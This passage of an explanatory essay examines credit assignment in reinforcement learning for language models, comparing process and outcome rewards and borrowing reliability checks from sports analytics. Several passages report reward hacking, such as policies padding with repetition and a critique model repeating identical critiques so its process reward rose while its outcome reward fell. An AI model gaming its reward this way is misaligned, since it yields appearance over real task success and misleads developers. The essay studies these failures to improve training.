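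The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists repetition and too few steps among the common exploits. It cites papers by Cheng and by Gao for the list, so it probably isn't independent evidence of how often these exploits occur.

### When every step has to be right

Adding up scores causes problems even if every score is accurate and the response has no padding. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which is correct 99 percent of the time. The average step score is 0.99, but if the errors are independent, all 100 steps are correct only about 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

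A sum can therefore be higher for the worse of two models. Suppose a second model writes a flawless proof half the time and a proof with ten wrong steps the other half. Its proofs average 95 correct steps, compared with 99 for the model in Emadi's example, but 50 percent of them are valid, compared with 37 percent.

Rewarding only proofs in which every step is correct gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from. If each step is correct 90 percent of the time, only about one 100-step proof in 38,000 has no errors. Emadi therefore proposes rewarding the sum of the step scores at first and moving gradually toward their product as the model improves.

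If every score is either 0 or 1, the minimum and the product are the same, since both equal 1 only when all the steps are correct. PURE's minimum is therefore close to the standard for a proof, where every step must be correct. It is too strict for a solution in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, unless the process reward model still gives the mistaken step a high score.

### Credit that goes out of date

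Training changes the policy, which changes the value of every prefix. Suppose a model can attempt an integral with a routine method or an unusual substitution, and chooses each half the time. At first it succeeds 50 percent of the time with the routine method and 20 percent with the substitution. The value of the prompt is the average of these, 0.35, so the routine method gets a credit of 0.15 and the substitution gets −0.15.

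Later, the model has learned how to finish the problem after the substitution. It now succeeds 80 percent of the time with the substitution and 60 percent with the routine method. The correct credits are now 0.1 for the substitution and −0.1 for the routine method. An estimator that developers froze at the start still returns the old credits, and using them as weights in training pushes the model away from the better method.

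The same outdated credits do no harm in this example when they are used as rewards. The substitution starts with −0.15, but the later steps add an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, for a total of 0.45. The routine method gets $0.15 + (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.25$. The totals differ by 0.2, as do the success rates.

Rewards that cancel leave the training signal noisy. The return of each step is again the final result minus a number that depends only on the prefix, so it contains all the randomness of the final result. To get a less noisy signal, developers have to use the estimates as weights, or at least give them more influence than later results. They then have to keep the estimates up to date.

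An estimator can also become less accurate when the policy starts writing text unlike anything in the estimator's training data. Gao and colleagues tried a version of their process reward with normalized scores. After two passes through the data, the policy's accuracy was 29.7 percent, nearly as high as when only final answers were rewarded. After five passes it was 12.4 percent, although the process reward model had not changed.

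Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers need to retrain the process reward model alongside the language model. PRIME already does this, and VinePPO avoids the problem by sampling fresh completions from the current policy.

### Does finer credit train better models?

In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers was enough to get few wrong answers and required fewer labels. But feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped to get few wrong steps. They generally recommend judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging the process otherwise.

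In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the individual steps of solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels was better at choosing among many finished solutions than a model trained on final answers. But this tested only selection, where the language model can't adapt to the scores because the solutions are already written. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models can do well at selection and still make training worse.

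DeepSeek's developers reached a similar conclusion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their paper on the reasoning model of that name, gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, which means that the language model exploits flaws in the reward. Retraining the process reward model takes extra resources and complicates the process.

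The researchers found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They also tried to improve the model repeatedly through a tree search guided by a value model, but had trouble making the value model accurate enough at each step. They give no measurements for either attempt, and they caution that their failures don't show that the methods can't work.

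Later comparisons are more favorable, but they differ in what they hold equal. Cheng and colleagues compared methods after the same number of training steps. SRPO beat GRPO on most tests with about the same number of responses per problem. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in less time. PRIME had mixed results against GRPO when both were trained on the same data.

Which of these quantities is equal matters a lot, because developers could also use the extra computation to sample more responses. Suppose a solution has ten steps, whose gradients are about equally large and unrelated to one another. With one weight for the whole solution, the variance $V(1-V)$ of the final result counts ten times toward the noise in the update, once for each step. With perfect credit for each step, the variances of the ten credits add up to $V(1-V)$, so it counts only once. Perfect credit therefore reduces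 the noise as much as sampling ten times as many solutions would.

Estimating that credit with nine completions from the prompt and after each step except the last takes about as many tokens as 50 full solutions. The training time increases by less, because the model doesn't have to train on the completions and software can generate many of them in parallel. VinePPO made each training iteration only up to two to five times slower. Finer credit can therefore work better than sampling more solutions and weighting all their tokens equally when both methods get the same amount of time, even if it works worse when both get the same number of tokens. The noise in nine completions reduces the benefit, though.

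For problems with checkable answers, finer credit probably speeds up learning when developers estimate it well and still reward correct final answers. The evidence that it leads to much better models in the end is weaker. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, the best process reward raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding final answers alone.

Finer credit is easier to justify for agents, because a single reward may have to cover dozens of actions. Zhang describes an "echo trap" in which agents trained on one reward per episode settled into repetitive, safe behavior. So repetition can also result from rewards that are too sparse, and removing step rewards doesn't always prevent it.

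### Tasks without an answer key

Much less is known about whether finer credit helps with jokes, advice or conversation. In mathematics, having correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept the model from exploiting the process rewards, but a joke has no correct answer to check. Developers could ask people to judge new responses throughout training, but they usually rely on a reward model, which the language model can exploit too.

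Uesato and colleagues recommend favoring feedback on the process when there is no complete measure of success. This is hard to follow because the feedback is also hard to check in those cases. A labeler can say whether an equation follows from the one before it, but it is much less clear what would make the third sentence of a condolence letter correct.

DeepSeek's developers had the same difficulty with complete responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model worked well as a judge when it could compare a short answer with a known one, but that this approach generalized poorly to open-ended and long-form writing. For general questions, the developers used reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and they warn that relying on reinforcement learning alone for poorly defined tasks can lead to reward hacking.

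A model can also exploit process rewards when its task is to judge responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to write critiques and earns process rewards when they resemble human ones. At first, the reward measured how many of the human points the critiques covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized irrelevant points worked for a while. Later in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the system that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments.

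The direct evidence on open-ended tasks comes mostly from methods that spread a reward model's score over a response, such as RED, attention weights and S2T-RLHF. Their gains were often small or inconsistent, and language models or reward models did most of the judging.

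## How can a claim about credit be tested?

Credit can be wrong even if training on it improves the model, because very different weights can produce the same average update. A claim that a token contributed 0.1 to a verdict therefore needs other evidence. Sports analysts can't look up a player's true contribution either, and they have developed checks that don't require a known right answer.

### Three checks on a sports metric

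Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, propose three ways to judge a metric by its statistical behavior. Discrimination is the share of the differences between players in one season that isn't due to chance:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{average chance variance of one player's figure}}{\text{total variance between players}}.$$

Resampling each team's games and recalculating every player's figure gives an estimate of the chance variance. For example, if a basketball player makes 36 percent of 300 three-point shots, that percentage has a standard error of 2.8 points. If players' true abilities have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, chance accounts for about 55 percent of the variance, and $D$, the remaining share, is 0.45.

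Stability is the share of the variance remaining after chance is removed that comes from lasting differences between players. Independence is the share of a metric's variation that other metrics can't predict.

Franks and colleagues calculated these figures for 70 basketball metrics and 40 hockey metrics. Three-point percentage was the worst basketball metric for both discrimination and stability, and more than half of its variation within a season was due to chance. Free-throw percentage was very stable from year to year but separated players poorly within a season. Hockey's plus-minus also separated players poorly, because games have so few goals. Five popular measures of overall basketball ability were largely redundant, since a single factor explained about 75 percent of their variation.

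A metric can score well on all three checks and still be useless. Franks and colleagues give the example of a player's birthplace zip code, which never changes, differs between players and is unrelated to other statistics. They suggest relevance as a fourth criterion. Credit based on comma counts would be useless in the same way, even though anyone who repeated the count would get the same answer.

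They also distinguish two uses of a metric. Whether a player can repeat last season's performance matters a great deal when deciding whom to hire, but not when deciding who deserves an award for that season. A token's credit in one finished response is like the award. A claim that unusual setups generally improve jokes is more like the hiring decision, so it has to hold up on new prompts.

### Does clutch hitting repeat?

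A batter's WPA depends on how well he hits, the leverage of his turns at bat, and whether he hits better when leverage is high, which analysts call clutch hitting. *Clutch Hitting Revisited* isolates clutch hitting by comparing a batter's win value with his linear weights, which count each kind of hit at its average worth.

Mills and Mills believed that their system tracked clutch ability. Dick Cramer used their data to test this in 1977, according to the Society for American Baseball Research (SABR). *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test* reports that he compared the clutch performance of 122 players in 1969 and 1970, found a low correlation, and concluded that clutch performance didn't repeat. Baseball Prospectus cites a later study by David Grabiner, which found a correlation of .01 between past and current clutch performance, with a standard deviation of .07.

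James (2008), in *Mapping the Fog*, objects that comparing one year with the next is an unreliable way to find out whether a skill is real. The objection has some merit when samples are small. If lasting ability accounts for a tenth of the variance in measured clutch performance, the correlation between seasons is only 0.1. With 122 players, its standard error is about 0.09, so a test like Cramer's would usually miss it. But *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test*, the article James was answering, argues that many studies have enough power to find such a relationship.

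In *Clutch hitting on a curve*, Mains (2018) reports that he and Palmer examined nearly 9,000 player-seasons since World War II and found no replicable clutch skill. Because the sample is so large, any clutch skill that does exist must be very small.

WPA as a whole may still repeat somewhat from season to season, because good hitters tend to stay good. In the discussion of FanGraphs' *Is WPA Predictive for Batters?*, one reader cites a year-to-year correlation of .01 for clutch hitting, but Tango concludes that WPA divided by leverage is as predictive as OPS, a standard measure of hitting.

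Totals that include leverage can change abruptly. The Hardball Times gives the example of the Baltimore Orioles' relief pitchers, whose WPA fell from 13.9 in 2012, the highest ever, to 0.42 in 2013. The 2012 figure was a poor forecast, but it still correctly measures how much those pitchers changed their team's chances of winning that year.

### Very reliable ratings in handball

Broermann, Mueller and colleagues (2026) adapted VAEP to handball in *H-VAEP and H-xT* and tested it on three seasons of Germany's Handball Bundesliga. When they split a season's game days at random into two sets, the correlation between players' ratings in the two sets was at least 0.98, compared with 0.25 for VAEP in the Premier League. The correlation between ratings in consecutive seasons was at least 0.96. The rating per ten minutes of attacking play scored 0.994 for discrimination and 0.999 for stability.

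A handball game provides much more information than a soccer game, because the team with the ball scores within ten actions in 17.3 percent of game states, compared with 1.5 percent in soccer. But some of the reliability may come from lasting differences between positions. Wings, for example, get only 3 percent of their value from passes, while center backs get 63 percent. For this reason, Franks and colleagues advise calculating reliability within groups of similar players.

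The ratings also overlap heavily with existing statistics. Total handball VAEP has a correlation of 0.72 with goals and an independence of only 0.147.

### What if somebody else had taken the attempt?

None of these checks shows what would have happened without the player. Susmann and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Counterfactual Combine*, borrow an approach from the evaluation of hospitals, which also treat patients of differing difficulty. They imagine giving a player's attempts to somebody else. Let $Y$ be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $X$ describe its circumstances, and let $\mu(a', X)$ be the chance that player $a'$ would succeed in those circumstances. Player $a$'s performance above random replacement is then

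$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(a', X) \mid a\big].$$

The first version is the player's actual success rate minus the rate expected if each attempt had gone to one of the league's $m$ players at random. The second reassigns attempts mostly to players who usually face similar ones. The third gives all the league's attempts to a single player. Only the third can properly rank players, because it judges everyone on the same attempts.

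Susmann and D'Alessandro applied all three versions to 9,786 field goal attempts by 46 American football kickers, adjusting for distance, weather, playing surface and other circumstances. Justin Tucker did significantly better than his replacements in the first two. No kicker did significantly worse, probably because teams don't keep bad kickers.

These comparisons measure causal effects only if two assumptions hold. First, the recorded circumstances must include everything that affects both who takes an attempt and whether it succeeds. Second, the comparison players must have had some chance of taking attempts like these. If a coach never lets a weak kicker try a long field goal, there is no data on how that kicker would do.

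### Replacing a token

Researchers testing a language model can satisfy both assumptions by restoring a prefix, choosing the next token themselves, and letting the policy finish the response. The prefix corresponds to the attempt and the token to the player. If the replacement token is a fresh draw from the policy, the expected difference in win probability between the original token and the replacement is exactly the original token's WPA.

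As in the football example, the credit for an ending depends on what replaces it, so the three different figures below are all correct. After the unusual setup, the matching ending wins 90 percent of the time and the plain one 30 percent. The matching ending gets a credit of 0.6 if the plain ending replaces it. It gets 0.3 if the replacement is a fresh draw from the coin-flipping writer, and only 0.06 if the draw is from the skilled writer, who usually picks the matching ending anyway.

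A replacement test can check a credit method as a whole even when each measurement is very noisy. At each of many positions, the tester completes the response once after the original token and once after a replacement. If the credits are right, the difference in success should be 0.1 larger on average for tokens with 0.1 more credit, so plotting difference against credit should give a slope of 1. With success rates near 0.5 and credits that typically differ by 0.02, measuring this slope to within 0.25 takes about 20,000 pairs of completions. For steps whose credits typically differ by 0.16, about 300 pairs are enough.

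Even a perfect slope doesn't show that a method finds every important token. A method that gave correct credit to a few tokens and zero to the rest could pass if it missed the others at random. The result also applies only to the policy that finished the responses and the judge that scored them.

### Calibration, repetition and prediction

Other tests are cheaper, but a bad method can pass each of them:

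| Test | What passing shows | What could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the estimate | Random error is small | A count of commas |
| Compare predicted and actual win rates | The prefix values are right on average | One constant value for every prefix |
| Predict results on new prompts | The value model generalizes | A model that only recognizes easy prompts |

For the first test, the replica floor is how much estimates disagree when nothing is supposed to have changed. Repeating an estimate with the same random numbers tests only the software, so testing for sampling error requires new completions.

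Prefix values are calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the responses given a win probability of 0.7 go on to win. The handball model did very well on this test, with predicted chances of scoring that differed from the actual rates by an average of 0.006 over 2.83 million game states. Yet the value it assigns to one slow pass, −0.007, is about the same size as that error. The error may largely cancel when we subtract neighboring values, but this test can't show whether it does.

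Calibration may guarantee little about credit, as the joke example shows. The coin-flipping writer wins half the time, so a model that predicts 0.5 for every prefix and every finished joke is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives no credit to any setup or ending. Calibrated values can also give the wrong credit, as they did when the data mixed jokes from a skilled and a clumsy writer.

Correct credits average zero after every prefix, so a stricter test checks whether anything in the prefix predicts the next credit. For example, if tokens that open a paragraph earned 0.03 on average, the values just before them would be too low. Always predicting 0.5 fails this test at the verdict, because the finished joke clearly predicts whether the judge will like it.

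Values closer to the truth predict results on new prompts better, but small improvements are hard to detect. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, where lower is better. If the true values are near 0.5, a model whose values are exactly right and one whose values are all off by 0.02 differ in score by only 0.0004 on average. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 10,000 independent results.

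A model may also predict better by using information that shouldn't affect credit. When Broermann and colleagues let their model see the last six actions instead of three, its Brier score for predicting scoring improved from 0.1122 to 0.1117. But the longer history made it easier for a classifier to recognize which team was playing. They kept the shorter history so that players would get less credit for being on a good team. Developers could check a value model the same way, by testing whether a classifier can identify the writer from the prefix.

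Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhou and Guan (2026) point out in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* that a more accurate model may still rank the available players in the same order, so the team makes the same choice. Similarly, PPO's value networks looked well trained but were poor at picking the best next step.

### When a record can't settle the question

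Zhang sets out when a comparison identifies credit at all. Let $u$ be the unit in question, such as a token or tool call, $a$ the action that was taken, and $a'$ a replacement drawn from a stated distribution $q$. The credit is the expected difference in reward,

$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}\big[R(u \leftarrow a) - R(u \leftarrow a') \mid z, \rho\big],$$

where $z$ is the complete state before the unit and $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterwards, including the policy that continues and the way the result is judged. Zhang proves that if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same protocol, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of this quantity. Both actions must also be possible in that state and mean the same thing in both branches.

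Without restoring the state, a researcher may not even learn whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent can run command 0 or command 1. It sees a screenshot showing which of two versions of a program is installed, and always picks the command with the same number. The log doesn't keep the screenshot, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

| Version | Command in the log | Result in the log | Other command in world A | Other command in world B |
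|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Success | Success | Failure |
| 1 | 1 | Success | Failure | Success |

In world A, command 1 always works and command 0 works half the time, so command 1 is better by 0.5. In world B, command 1 is worse by 0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more logs wouldn't show which command is better.

Hidden state is mainly a problem for agents. When one known model writes a response without tools, the text so far is nearly the complete state, and the model samples the next token from known probabilities. The difficulty in that case is getting enough data. But a dataset from several unidentified writers has a hidden state, because the writer affects both the choice of setup and the quality of the ending.

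Zhang sorts the evidence for credit into four tiers: comparisons from a restored state, analyses of existing records under explicit causal assumptions, counterfactuals that a model has only simulated, and predictions and other proxies. The last tier includes uncalibrated log-ratios and process reward model scores. Zhang accepts that evidence from any tier can be useful, provided the claim doesn't go beyond what that evidence supports.

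### A card for stating the claim

To make such claims easier to check, Zhang proposes a form called the CA-ID Card, with six fields. For VinePPO, which credits a reasoning step by sampling completions before and after it, a card might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and contrast | One step, compared with the policy's average next step |
| State | The prompt and the earlier steps |
| Source of the comparison | New completions from text fed back into the model |
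| What happens afterwards | The current policy finishes, and only the final answer counts |
| Support and uncertainty | Nine completions per prefix, with a standard error of up to 0.17 for each value |
| Use in training | As the advantage of every token in the step |

The card makes the claim precise, but the claim could still be false. Zhang adds that no independent authors or reviewers have tested the card yet.

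Zhang also audited what 42 papers on credit assignment report. Forty compared their method with one that gives a single weight to a whole response or episode, and 39 tested what their credit component added. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons. Half gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 10 repeated the training itself, including just one of the 15 papers on reasoning. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

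Failing to repeat training runs is a serious gap, because results can vary by several points between runs of the same method. But more complete reporting would mostly show whether the credit helps training, not how much any token contributed.

### Asking people about the parts

Another option is to ask people which parts of a response are good or bad. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this for long answers to questions in their 2023 project, Fine-Grained RLHF. Annotators marked three kinds of problem: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. The team then trained a separate reward model for each kind.

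The annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The reward models therefore work with clauses, sentences or whole answers. If people can't agree on the boundaries of an error, we can't use their labels to check small differences in credit between neighboring tokens.

In mathematics, people can usually point to the first wrong step. ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error or found none. It includes a solution only if three annotators agreed, so it leaves out many debatable cases. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by accepting everything. A model that accepts 95 percent of the correct solutions but finds 4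 percent of the errors scores about 8 out of 100.

In the Qwen team's comparison, the model trained on human labels scored about 16 points higher on this test than the one trained on completions. That gap would count against the model trained on completions if it were meant to grade steps, but it is weak evidence about whether the model measures contribution correctly.

Sampling new completions from just before and just after a step can help explain why people and a credit method disagree about it. Suppose people mark a step as wrong and the method gives it a credit of −0.02. If the model's success rate falls from 80 to 78 percent after the step, both are right, because the model usually recovers from the error. If the rate falls to 10 percent, the credit is wrong. Likewise, a valid step can deserve a good grade from a reader and a negative credit if the model succeeds less often after it.

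For jokes or advice, researchers could have one group of people mark weak sentences and another compare complete responses that differ in only one sentence. The second group's choices would measure how much that sentence affects the verdict, without a reward model. A few judgments of each version would be enough to detect a change from 30 to 90 percent in the share of favorable judgments. Detecting a change of two percentage points near 50 percent would take about 10,000 judgments in total.
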